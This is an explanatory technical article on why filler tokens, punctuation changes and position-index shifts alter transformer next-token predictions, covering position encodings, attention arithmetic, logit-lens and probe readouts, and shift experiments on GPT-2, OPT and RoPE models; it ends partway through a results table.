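# How filler words, punctuation and position shifts change next-token predictions in transformers

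## How a next-token prediction is made and what an inserted token changes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a small unit of text. Most current models are transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Adding a row of dots before the answer, doubling a space, or putting an unrelated sentence before the question doesn't change what the question means, and a human reader would give the same answer. The model's probabilities can still change, sometimes by enough to change its answer.

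Researchers study these *neutral edits* for two reasons. They want to test whether a model has *positional generalisation*, meaning that it behaves just as correctly when familiar content appears at positions, distances or lengths that were absent from its training. They also want to check the tools they use to read a model's internal states, since a neutral edit changes the input but not the correct answer. For both purposes, it helps to know where in the computation an added token can have an effect. The prompt "The capital of France is", with the answer " Paris", can illustrate most of these places.

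### From text to a probability

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its tokeniser splits the prompt into five: "The", " capital", " of", " France", " is". Each space belongs to the token after it, so " Paris" with a space and "Paris" without one are different vocabulary items. If the prompt ends with a stray space after "is", the correct next token becomes "Paris" without the space. The tokeniser splits longer or rarer words into several tokens. In a table in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which follows the model Ministral through a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, "Eiffel" takes up three positions: "E", "iff" and "el".

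Each position then carries a vector through the network. The vector starts as the token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model learned for that vocabulary item (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2). Each of the layers, 48 in that model, adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer.

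A layer makes two additions. If h_i is the vector at position i, then, leaving out a rescaling step before each addition,

m_i = h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

new h_i = m_i + FeedForward(m_i)

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. Only the attention heads read from other positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) explains, so information about " France" can reach the position of " is" only through attention.

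Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what an attention head does. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head adds up the values with those weights:

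s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_(r ≤ i) exp(s_ir)

output_i = W_O Σ_(j ≤ i) a_ij v_j

Here W_O is another learned matrix. Suppose a head at " is" has scores of 0, 1, 0, 3 and 1 for the five tokens. The softmax then gives " France" a weight of 0.73, and most of what the head adds at " is" comes from that token.

Both sums stop at i, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. This is called *causal* attention. The vectors computed for "The capital of France" are therefore the same whatever text comes next, so software that runs these models stores the keys and values of the text so far in a *KV cache*. For each new token, the model then only has to compute one new query, key and value per head and compare the query with the stored keys.

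After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at " is" and multiplies it by the *output matrix* W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary item. This gives 50,257 scores, the *logits*, which a final softmax turns into probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. If " Paris" has the highest logit, it is the model's top prediction. Position 5 is the *answer slot*, where the model must predict the first token of the answer. The model also predicts the next token at each of the other four positions. At " of", for instance, it computes a distribution over the tokens that might follow "The capital of".

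### How the model represents position

These formulas do not use the position numbers 4 or 5. Apart from the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens, a single attention layer treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. Most designs therefore add some information about position.

The older method is the *absolute position embedding*. The model has a second table with one vector per position number, and adds the vector for position i to the embedding of the token w_i that stands there. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, write this as

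x_i = θ_W[w_i] + θ_P[i]

GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models work this way. " France" at position 4 and " France" at position 104 enter the first layer as different vectors, and the model has to learn from training data that the difference usually doesn't matter. The table has a fixed number of rows, so the model cannot represent positions beyond the last one.

*Rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, puts position into the attention score instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes

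s_ij = q_iᵀ R_(j−i) k_j / √d

where R_(j−i) is a rotation that depends only on the difference between the two positions, so that a shift common to both cancels out. The pairs turn at different speeds. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), pair number ℓ, counting from zero, turns by b^(−2ℓ/d) radians per position, where b is a constant called the base. With the base of 10,000 in the code that accompanies EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* (2021), and queries of length 128, the fastest pair comes full circle about every six positions and the slowest only after some 54,000. RoPE rotates queries and keys and leaves the values alone, as *RoVE* (2026) points out. Within a layer, then, distance affects how much a head takes from an earlier token and has no bearing on what it takes.

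Some models have *no explicit encoding* (NoPE), and their score is the plain dot product:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

*RePo* (2025) treats a model without positional encoding as a special case of RoPE in which every token has the same position number. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text (lower is better). The model without an encoding reached 13.10, close to the 13.05 of the model with a learned table of absolute positions. The model with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, reached 12.51.

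Haviv and colleagues conjecture that a model can infer position from causal attention, because a token at position i can attend to exactly i tokens. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, for example, the first token gets a weight of 1/4 at position 4 and 1/8 at position 8, and later layers can use the difference. The researchers tested the idea on masked language models, which fill in blanks using the tokens on both sides. Without a position encoding these models did badly, with a perplexity of 147 against about 4 for the same architecture with one. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, in a causal model without a position encoding. The probe did no better than chance in the first layer, but by the middle of the network it located tokens about as well as in the model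 with learned positions.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) perform better throughout training than models with no position encoding (NoPE). Some recent hybrid models nevertheless omit the encoding from some of their layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls relative encodings, of which RoPE is the best known, the industry standard, and describes this recent change in hybrid models. These models alternate local layers, which mix information mainly among nearby tokens, with global layers, which can attend to the whole text. In some of them, such as Kimi K3, the global layers have no position encoding. The paper argues that the local layers provide information about relative position instead. If a local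 layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, the averages at two neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, and the overlap shrinks as the positions move apart. Nearby vectors therefore end up more alike than distant ones, and the global layers can learn to use that similarity as a measure of distance. Earlier work cited in the paper found that probes could not recover absolute position from such hybrids, though they could from models that use global NoPE attention throughout. A model can therefore be sensitive to position without an explicit encoding, and what it is sensitive to depends on the rest of its design.

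### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's last step directly to the vector h from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This is possible because the residual stream has the same length at every layer.

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model computes its output from the hidden state h plus the sum of everything the later layers add, while the logit lens sets that sum to zero. At the last layer nothing remains to be added, so the lens gives exactly the model's own prediction.

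The Ministral table shows such readings for the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris". At " of", the last token before the answer, the top token under the lens is "city" at layers 23 and 24 and "Paris" from layer 25 onward. At " in", three tokens earlier, the top token is already "Paris" at layer 23 and remains so through the last layer, although the sentence continues with "the". "Paris" is a reasonable prediction there, because "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" is also a good sentence. A logit lens reading concerns the next token at one position, and that token may differ from the one in the text.

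A *readout* is any method that turns a hidden state into a claim about what the model represents or predicts, such as the logit lens or a probe. The logit lens reuses the model's own output matrix and needs no training, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a property the researcher chooses. Two refinements of the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first transform the hidden state to account for what the later layers usually do to it.

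### What one insertion changes

Adding a single token to a prompt changes at least four things at once.

- **Which tokens are present.** Attention weights sum to 1, so a new token takes a share. In the invented example above, put a dot in front of the prompt and give it a score of 1 at " is". The weight on " France" drops from 0.73 to 0.66 even if all the other scores stay as they were.
- **The position numbers of later tokens.** Every token after the insertion moves up by one.
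- **The number of positions at which the model computes.** In the largest GPT-2 an extra token means another pass through 48 layers, and later positions can read the results. A dot carries no information about France, but the vector above the dot can, because attention can copy information there.
- **How usual the text is.** Few documents contain "The capital of France is . . . Paris". A model that learned from ordinary text may reasonably expect something else after a row of dots.

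Deleting a token mixes the same four effects. Ferrando and colleagues describe a standard way to estimate how much a token matters, which is to remove it and measure how far the probability of the output falls. If the probability doesn't change, the token is judged to have had no influence. But removing the token also shifts every later token one position earlier and takes away one position's worth of computation, so a change in the probability may not come from the missing word.

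Changing the position numbers while leaving the text alone isolates their effect. Sinha and colleagues call this a phase shift, though *index shift* is a plainer name. They number the n tokens of a sentence 1 + k, 2 + k, …, n + k instead of 1, 2, …, n. With k = 100, the position numbers are 101, 102, 103, …, n + 100. The model receives no additional text, and the distances between the sentence's tokens stay the same.

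An *insertion* adds real tokens, and its effect depends heavily on where they go. The table compares an index shift of 3 with two ways of inserting three dots, each a separate token.

| Case | Tokens with their position numbers | " France" | Answer slot | Distance | Positions computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | The 1, capital 2, of 3, France 4, is 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Index shift, k = 3 | The 4, capital 5, of 6, France 7, is 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
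| Dots before the whole prompt | . 1, . 2, . 3, The 4, capital 5, of 6, France 7, is 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Dots between question and answer | The 1, capital 2, of 3, France 4, is 5, . 6, . 7, . 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The answer slot is at position 8 in all three edited cases. Only the last case changes the distance from the question to the answer slot, so it is a different kind of test. A model's predictions could be unaffected by where a sentence starts and still get worse when the answer comes further from the question.

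Shifting the indices and putting dots in front give the prompt the same position numbers. If the dots change the prediction and the index shift does not, the new numbers alone can't be the reason, and the explanation must involve the dots themselves, the extra computation or the oddness of the text. Sinha and colleagues chose to shift the numbers because adding text changes the context as well as the positions. In their example, the phrase "smoking kills" occupies positions 2–3 in "Kim said smoking kills" and positions 13–14 after a long opening about what most adult Americans believed in the 90s. The phrase means the same in both sentences, but its hidden states would differ even in a model with no sensitivity to absolute position, because the words in front differ. An index shift can't be applied to a model without an explicit position encoding, which has no position numbers to shift.

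In the last row of the table, the five question tokens keep their position numbers, and because attention is causal, the dots after them can't affect them. Their vectors at every layer and their entries in the KV cache are therefore the same as in the original prompt. Any change in the prediction must come from how the dots attend to the question and what they add. When the dots come before the question, every vector in the prompt may change.

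The last row complicates the comparison because the model predicts " Paris" from the vector above " is" in the original prompt, but from the vector above a dot after the insertion. A researcher can avoid this by ending both versions with the same cue, as in "What is the capital of France? Answer:" and "What is the capital of France? . . . Answer:". The colon is then the last token in both, and the dots only push it further from the question.

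### How to measure the change

Four measures recur in the literature, and they can disagree about the same edit.

The *top-1 change rate* is the share of positions at which the most likely next token differs after the edit. After an insertion, the comparison must match each original token with itself at its new position (" is" at position 5 with " is" at position 8) and skip the inserted tokens, which have no counterpart. The *change in log-likelihood* is the correct token's log-probability after the edit minus its log-probability before the edit. A negative value means the edit made the correct token less likely.

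*KL divergence* compares the whole distribution. For a distribution P before the edit and Q after it,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, " Paris" and " Lyon", and an edit moved their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.092

in units called nats (0.13 bits), up to rounding. The change in log-likelihood for " Paris" is ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The top token is " Paris" both times, so the top-1 measure registers nothing. Now take an edit that moves the probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The top token changes, yet the KL divergence is only 0.0008. A high top-1 change rate can therefore come from many near-ties, and a low one can hide a large loss of confidence.

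KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.105 instead of 0.092. *interpreting GPT* carries a correction on this point, because it first described the prediction as moving along a path from layer to layer, and readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. Measurements by Belrose and colleagues help show what counts as a large value. They averaged each model's predictions over a corpus and found a divergence of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model, compared with 4 to 5 bits at most layers between GPT-Neo-2.7B's final output and its logit lens readings.

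*Task accuracy* is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but also the least sensitive. If an edit to a set of 100 questions turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed.

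## Four explanations of why a neutral edit changes a prediction

Researchers have four main explanations for why a neutral edit changes a prediction. The edit may shift the position numbers, add or remove room for computation, or turn the text into a different kind of text, or the problem may lie in the tool they use to look inside the model. The right fix depends on the explanation. A model that has overfitted to position numbers needs a different encoding or different training, but if a probe breaks when someone adds a comma, the probe needs replacing and the model may be fine.

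### The model has tied what it learned to position numbers

A sentence means the same wherever it starts in the context window, so a systematic model should encode it the same way at every position. Models could learn this during training, because developers pack several sentences into each window, which makes sentences start at many positions. But Sinha and colleagues argue that models with absolute position embeddings still rely too much on position numbers, using "position shortcuts" during training and overfitting to specific positions during fine-tuning.

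Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, give an algebraic version of the argument. Take two tokens at positions a and b, with content vectors x_a and x_b and position vectors p_a and p_b. With absolute embeddings, the attention score between them is, up to scaling,

(x_a + p_a)ᵀ W (x_b + p_b) = x_aᵀ W x_b + x_aᵀ W p_b + p_aᵀ W x_b + p_aᵀ W p_b

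where W combines the query and key matrices. Now insert k irrelevant tokens just before the block of text that contains both. The first term stays the same, but the other three now contain p_(a+k) and p_(b+k). The changes could cancel out, but only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values, so the score almost surely differs. With RoPE, the shift cancels out and the score stays the same.

A changed score does not necessarily make the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues study models that search through possible solutions step by step, and assume without proof that a changed score at a critical step permanently sends the search down a wrong branch. The algebra also treats the content vectors as fixed, which is accurate only in the first layer, so a real insertion can still affect a rotary model.

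*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) applies the same test to other encodings. ALiBi and the relative schemes of T5, Shaw and Transformer-XL pass because their positional terms depend only on the difference between two positions. Models without any positional encoding pass trivially. The fixed sinusoidal encodings of the original transformer do not pass in general, even though a shift simply rotates them. The model adds them to the content and multiplies the sum by learned matrices, which need not preserve that rotation.

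*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) explains why training may never correct the problem. If no training text is longer than L_max tokens, the position vectors beyond L_max are never used during training, so their gradient is zero. They keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if training includes weight decay, and therefore contain no information about the task. An attention head that should copy the token three places back instead learns to give more weight to particular position numbers inside the trained range, and it still does so on longer texts. A rotary head learns a rule about the offset, "three back", which applies at any length.

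An edit can also change distances and the total length, and relative encodings give no guarantee there. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) separates a model that can't handle unseen positions from one that can't handle unseen distances between related tokens. Length brings a further difficulty, which Singh and colleagues call dilution. Even if a head always gives the right token its highest score, that token's weight falls as the text grows. In a text of L tokens, the weight is

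a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) r)

where r is the average of exp(score of another token − score of the right token). Suppose r stays at 0.01. The weight is then 0.92 at 10 tokens, 0.50 at 100 and 0.09 at 1,000. The head still ranks the right token first, but most of what it collects at 1,000 tokens comes from elsewhere.

### Empty-looking tokens are places to compute and store

Filler tokens give the model more vectors to compute with. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) calls these *expanded computation spaces*.

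*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives an example of how a model could use filler dots. The task is to decide whether any three of the digit pairs 05, 75, 22 and 13 sum to 00, adding digit by digit and dropping the tens. There are six ways to choose two of the four pairs, so in one layer, six dots can each attend to a different two and add them. In the next layer, each dot attends to the inputs again and checks whether a third pair brings its sum to 00. The dot that added 22 and 13 has 35, and adding 75 gives 00. The answer position then only needs to attend to the dots and detect whether any found a match.

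Pfau and colleagues say that the benefit depends only on spare capacity in the model's activations, so a passage of "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the question could work as well as dots.

This extra capacity is limited, however, because every dot passes through the same number of layers, and one dot can use another's result only in a later layer. A longer row of dots therefore doesn't help with a calculation that has more dependent steps than the model has layers. Formally, a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. A written chain of thought can go beyond TC⁰ because each generated token feeds a result back into the first layer. Pfau and colleagues also found that small models learn to use filler only when trained on examples designed to teach it.

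*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a relay in large models that had no such training. The filler attends to the question, the answer slot attends to the filler, and this route largely replaces the direct one from answer slot to question. Filler can help in this way only if it comes after the question, because under causal attention, dots placed before the question cannot attend to it.

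The same argument applies to tokens already in the text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) propose in *LLM-Microscope* that models use punctuation marks, articles and prepositions as "aggregators of memory". A comma means little by itself, so its vector has room for a summary of the preceding clause, and later tokens can attend to the comma instead of to each word. Deleting the comma would also remove that summary. The researchers based this proposal on attempts to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states, which worked best for these minor tokens. This shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

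### A different text calls for a different prediction

The word "neutral" describes what an edit does to the meaning for a human reader. The training objective contains no term for meaning. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that an unrestricted model would minimise its training loss by reproducing the frequencies in its data:

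p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

The context here is the exact string of tokens. Suppose "The capital of France is" occurs 200 times in the data and " Paris" follows 150 times. The ideal probability for " Paris" is then 0.75. Suppose also that "The capital of France" followed by a row of dots occurs 20 times, mostly in tables of contents, where a page number comes next, so the ideal prediction is a page number. A model that gave " Paris" the same probability in both cases would fit its data worse.

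Few long strings occur more than once in the training data, so a real model has to generalise from similar text. On this account, a neutral edit changes the prediction because it changes which documents the prompt resembles. It can also change the tokens themselves, as a stray space does. We should therefore expect at least some neutral edits to change a model's predictions.

Filler tokens may also change a prediction without supporting any hidden calculation. A counting sequence between question and answer might make the prompt look like a test, or another setting in which correct answers usually follow. Even a sequence that is identical for every question, and so carries no information about any answer, can act as what Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) call a procedural cue in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They saw a related effect when lists of animals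 or fruits led one model to produce long outputs instead of short answers. The filler's position matters too. Jang and colleagues suggest that a long row of filler after "Answer:" makes more filler the most likely continuation, while the same row before "Answer:" leaves the cue for an answer at the end.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, predictions should get worse as the edited text becomes less familiar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use perplexity to measure how far an edited statement is from the training data, reasoning that a model assigns low probability to text when its training data contained little like it.

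Haller and colleagues argue that the response is a problem because knowledge that works only in familiar wording is shallow. One could reply that documents full of typos may also contain more factual errors, so a model that gives the right answer a lower probability after a typo is predicting well. This argument is weaker for a doubled space, which has little to do with whether an author knows the capital of France. It also doesn't help a user who wants the correct answer rather than the likeliest continuation.

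### The readout fails and the prediction hardly changes

When a researcher reads a middle layer with a lens or a probe, the instrument becomes another possible source of the change. The logit lens, for instance, reads the hidden state h and leaves out r, the sum of what the later layers add. Suppose that an edit adds a vector e to h and that the later layers respond by adding r − e. The final vector is

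(h + e) + (r − e) = h + r

so the prediction is exactly the same as before, although the lens now reads h + e and may show a different top token.

Switching to another lens may only replace one weakness with another. Brauer and colleagues call the logit lens coarse. It is unreliable in early layers, and it misses computation in the attention pattern and information in directions that the output matrix doesn't use. They argue that a tuned lens would, if anything, be biased toward the final output, because it is trained to match the final distribution rather than the intermediate value a researcher may be looking for.

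Probes can fail in a similar way. A probe might read a single number from the hidden state, +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with its threshold at 0. If a typo adds 3 to both, the numbers become 4 and 2, and the probe classifies every statement as true. The two kinds of statement still differ, so a new probe with its threshold at 3 can separate them. But if the typo moves both kinds to 3, no threshold can.

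Haller and colleagues use this difference to argue against a pure readout failure. True and false statements become harder to separate even when the probes are both trained and tested on the edited statements, so an outdated threshold can't explain the decline. Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation itself is brittle. They see the same decline when they ask the model directly and compare its probabilities for "true" and "false". That method needs no trained probe, which weakens the objection that the information survives in a form that neither their linear probe nor their three-layer network can extract.

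Even an edit's effect on the final output depends on which position one measures. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) finds that repeating a word makes it more likely immediately after the repetitions but can make it less likely one clause later. Two researchers who tested different positions could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### Where the explanations agree and where they differ

Several of these explanations can apply to one edit, because an insertion changes positions, computation and text at once. Baherwani and colleagues therefore do not attribute the benefit of filler to extra computation alone. In one of their tests, the benefit remained when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, so computation about the question at the filler positions cannot explain that result.

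The computation and familiarity explanations may depend on each other. A model can use spare positions for computation only if it learned to during training, and Jang and colleagues expect filler to work better when it resembles sequences that are common in training text. Izzo found strong positional invariance in Pythia, a family of models with rotary encodings. Position numbers would therefore be a poor explanation of changes in these models' predictions, though the models could still be sensitive to wording.

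The line between the position and input-distribution explanations is partly a matter of definition. A text that starts at position 101 with nothing in front of it is unfamiliar input for a model with absolute position embeddings. Sinha and colleagues got better results from shifted sentences after putting an end-of-sentence token in front. In training, that token often separates one packed text from the next. In the table below, the distribution explanation covers only the text, because a broader version would also predict a change after every position shift, which would make the two explanations hard to test against each other.

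Each cell gives the expected result if that explanation alone applied. Scrambled filler is a familiar sequence, such as a count or the alphabet, in shuffled order.

| Edit | Position | Computation and storage | Input distribution | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index shift | Prediction changes with absolute embeddings, but not with RoPE | No change, since the number of positions is the same | No change, since the text is the same | Output stays the same; with absolute embeddings, a lens or probe may move |
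| Filler before the question | With absolute embeddings, same effect as an equal index shift; with RoPE, only dilution | No benefit, since the filler can't read the question | Change depends on how unusual the opening is | Output stays the same; lens or probe may move |
| Filler after the question | Worse as the answer slot moves to unfamiliar positions or distances | Better on tasks with steps that can run in parallel | Better or worse, depending on what usually follows such filler | Output stays the same; lens or probe may move |
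| Scrambled filler | Same as ordered filler of equal length | Same as ordered filler if any token will do | Different from ordered filler, and probably worse | Same output for both orders; lens readings may differ |
| Deleted punctuation | No worse than moving the remaining words the same distance | Worse, especially when the answer depends on distant text | Worse the stranger the text becomes | Output stays the same; a probe trained on normal text may fail |
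| Edit that moves a probe but not the output | Unexpected, unless later layers compensate for the new position | Unexpected, unless the model has the information elsewhere too | Unexpected, since the predicted distribution should move | Expected, since the probe relies on something that the output does not |

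## Shifting position numbers while keeping the text the same

An index shift changes only the position numbers, so any change in the prediction must come from them. In models with absolute position embeddings, predictions change, often drastically, but in models with rotary embeddings (RoPE), they stay the same apart from rounding errors.

### What a shift does to an attention score

With absolute embeddings, and leaving out the learned query and key matrices, the attention score between tokens at positions i and j is (x_i + p_i) · (x_j + p_j), where x is a content vector and p a position vector. A shift by k leaves the content term x_i · x_j alone and changes the rest by

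x_i · (p_(j+k) − p_j) + (p_(i+k) − p_i) · x_j + p_(i+k) · p_(j+k) − p_i · p_j

Suppose the tokens are at positions 10 and 7, with content vectors x_i = (1, 0) and x_j = (1, 1), and the model's position table contains these invented rows:

| Position | Position vector |
|---|---|
| 7 | (0.2, 0.1) |
| 10 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| 107 | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| 110 | (0.3, −0.2) |

The score before and after a shift of 100 is then

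(1.1, 0.3) · (1.2, 1.1) = 1.65

(1.3, −0.2) · (0.9, 1.4) = 0.89

The content term x_i · x_j contributes 1 to both scores, and the position terms make up the rest. The drop of 0.76 cuts the earlier token's attention weight, relative to a token whose score stayed the same, to less than half its former value (e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47).

The model learns each row of the table separately, and nothing in the architecture forces the position terms to cancel. According to Zhang and colleagues, they would cancel if the rows repeated every k positions, or if the differences between rows lay in directions that the query and key matrices map to zero. Training might bring a model close to the second case, so only measurements can show how much the attention scores of real models change.

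RoPE adds no position vectors. Take one pair of numbers from the query and the matching pair from the key, both equal to (1, 0) before rotation, and let the pair turn by 0.1 radian per position. At position 10 the query has turned by 1.0 radian, and at position 7 the key has turned by 0.7. Their dot product is

cos(1.0) cos(0.7) + sin(1.0) sin(0.7) = 0.4132 + 0.5421 = 0.9553

At positions 110 and 107 the angles are 11.0 and 10.7 radians, and the dot product is

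cos(11.0) cos(10.7) + sin(11.0) sin(10.7) = −0.0013 + 0.9566 = 0.9553

Both results equal cos(0.3), because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), and the difference between the angles is 0.3 both times. The query and key don't need to start out in the same direction. If the angle between them is φ before rotation, the score for a pair that turns by θ per position is

|q| |k| cos((i − j)θ + φ)

and a shift common to i and j cancels out.

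In exact arithmetic, an index shift can't change any prediction of a model that uses RoPE. RoPE doesn't change the value vectors, so if the attention scores in the first layer stay the same, the layer's output does too. The second layer then receives the same input as before, and so on up to the final logits. The same is true of models that use ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

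### Early tests on GPT-2, OPT and RoBERTa

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues tested eleven models with learned absolute position embeddings, ranging from 123 million to 30 billion parameters. They included RoBERTa and BART, which were trained to restore masked or corrupted text, and GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained to predict the next token.

All the models did badly when the researchers shifted every token. Performance improved significantly when they kept the start token of the masked models at position 1 and shifted only the rest, so that a shift of 100 produced the positions 1, 102, 103, …, n + 100. Putting the end-of-sentence token in front of the sentence helped further. To make the comparison fairer, they kept these special tokens in all the experiments they report, with and without a shift. Their results therefore likely understate the effect of the shift alone. The results also reflect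 a second change, because the distance between the fixed start token and the sentence grows by k.

The first test used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Shifting the position numbers sharply lowered scores for every model except RoBERTa, and the next-token predictors did worst. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. OPT with 350 million parameters handled the shifts better than a GPT-2 of similar size.

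The researchers suggest a reason why shifts harm next-token predictors more than masked models. As Haviv and colleagues had argued, causal attention lets a model infer a token's position from the number of tokens it can attend to. After a shift of 100, the fifth token can still attend to only five tokens, but its position vector belongs to position 105. A masked model sees the text on both sides, so it has no such count that could conflict with the position vectors. Attention patterns are consistent with this difference. Over 5,000 BLiMP sentences, a shift drastically changed how locally or globally GPT-2's heads attended in every layer, while RoBERTa's heads were much more stable.

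Sinha and colleagues then gave OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters six standard tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and paraphrase detection. The prompts contained either no worked examples or five. Accuracy fell on most tasks, by 2% to 40% with five examples and more steeply with none. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones and often did worse. The researchers propose that a model must see many combinations of words at every position to learn that position doesn't matter, and that a larger model may need more data to do so.

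The results were poor, and accuracy did not fall steadily as k grew. For some prompts the best shift was not zero. For example, the 30-billion-parameter model did best on paraphrase detection without examples at a shift of 300. Some of this could be chance. One task has only 277 test questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of three percentage points. With scores this noisy, the best one will sometimes fall at a non-zero shift even if shifting has no effect. But chance can't explain the sharp decline on most of the other tasks.

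Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. The researchers fine-tuned smaller versions of all four model families on three classification tasks with position shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, then tested each fine-tuned model at every shift. Performance dropped whenever the training and test shifts differed, which suggests overfitting to the positions used in fine-tuning. But models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than models trained and tested at zero. Overfitting during fine-tuning can't explain that, so at least part of the preference for low positions must come from pretraining.

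### The same shift with nothing added

Zhang and colleagues shifted every position number without inserting any tokens. They also included models with relative encodings, which Sinha and colleagues had left out because a shift should not affect them.

Their detailed experiment covers eight models. GPT-2 (124 and 355 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million and 1.3 billion) use absolute embeddings. Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion) and SmolLM2 (360 million) use RoPE. Each model processed 512 sequences of 512 tokens, once with position numbers 0 to 511 and once with k to 511 + k, for k = 16, 64 and 256. All the position numbers were within the range the models had trained on. A quarter of the sequences were Python source files, a quarter strings of nested brackets, and half search traces from *Countdown*, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers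 and reach a target.

Four models, three shifts and four types of text give 48 combinations for each kind of encoding. The table shows the range or the largest value across those combinations, calculated in 32-bit precision.

| Measure | Absolute embeddings | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a first-layer attention score, relative to the largest score | 0.42–1.19 | At most 0.0000062 |
| Top-1 change rate | 14.0–87.4% | At most 0.038% |
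| Fall in log-likelihood, in nats per token | 0.20–6.77 | Not reported |

In the models with absolute embeddings, the largest change in a score was about as big as the scores themselves. The fall in log-likelihood means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token dropped by a factor of between 1.2 and about 870.

The 0.038% for RoPE is about 25 of the 65,536 positions in one combination, and in every case the two most likely tokens were almost tied. To check that rounding caused these changes, Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculations in 64-bit precision. The largest change in any attention score, across all layers, was then 4.4 × 10⁻¹² times the largest score.

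None of the texts were ordinary prose, so the exact rates for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo may not apply to a question about France. The RoPE result should still apply, because the algebra does not depend on the text.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Software that serves language models can shift position numbers by accident. Zhang and colleagues reproduced three ways this happens and compared them with a direct shift. They used 33 models trained only to predict the next token, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Twelve used absolute position embeddings (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), sixteen used RoPE (Pythia, GPT-J, OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5) and five used ALiBi (BLOOM).

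Each model answered 3,000 questions, and only exact matches counted as correct. The tasks were copying words, reversing them, closing brackets, adding small numbers, completing a line of a Countdown trace, and finding the value that belongs to a key in a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens. The table shows the results in 32-bit precision. The losses for absolute embeddings are for a shift of 256, and the last column covers all shifts from 16 to 1,024.

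| Situation | What happens to the numbers | Accuracy lost with absolute embeddings | Accuracy change with RoPE or ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
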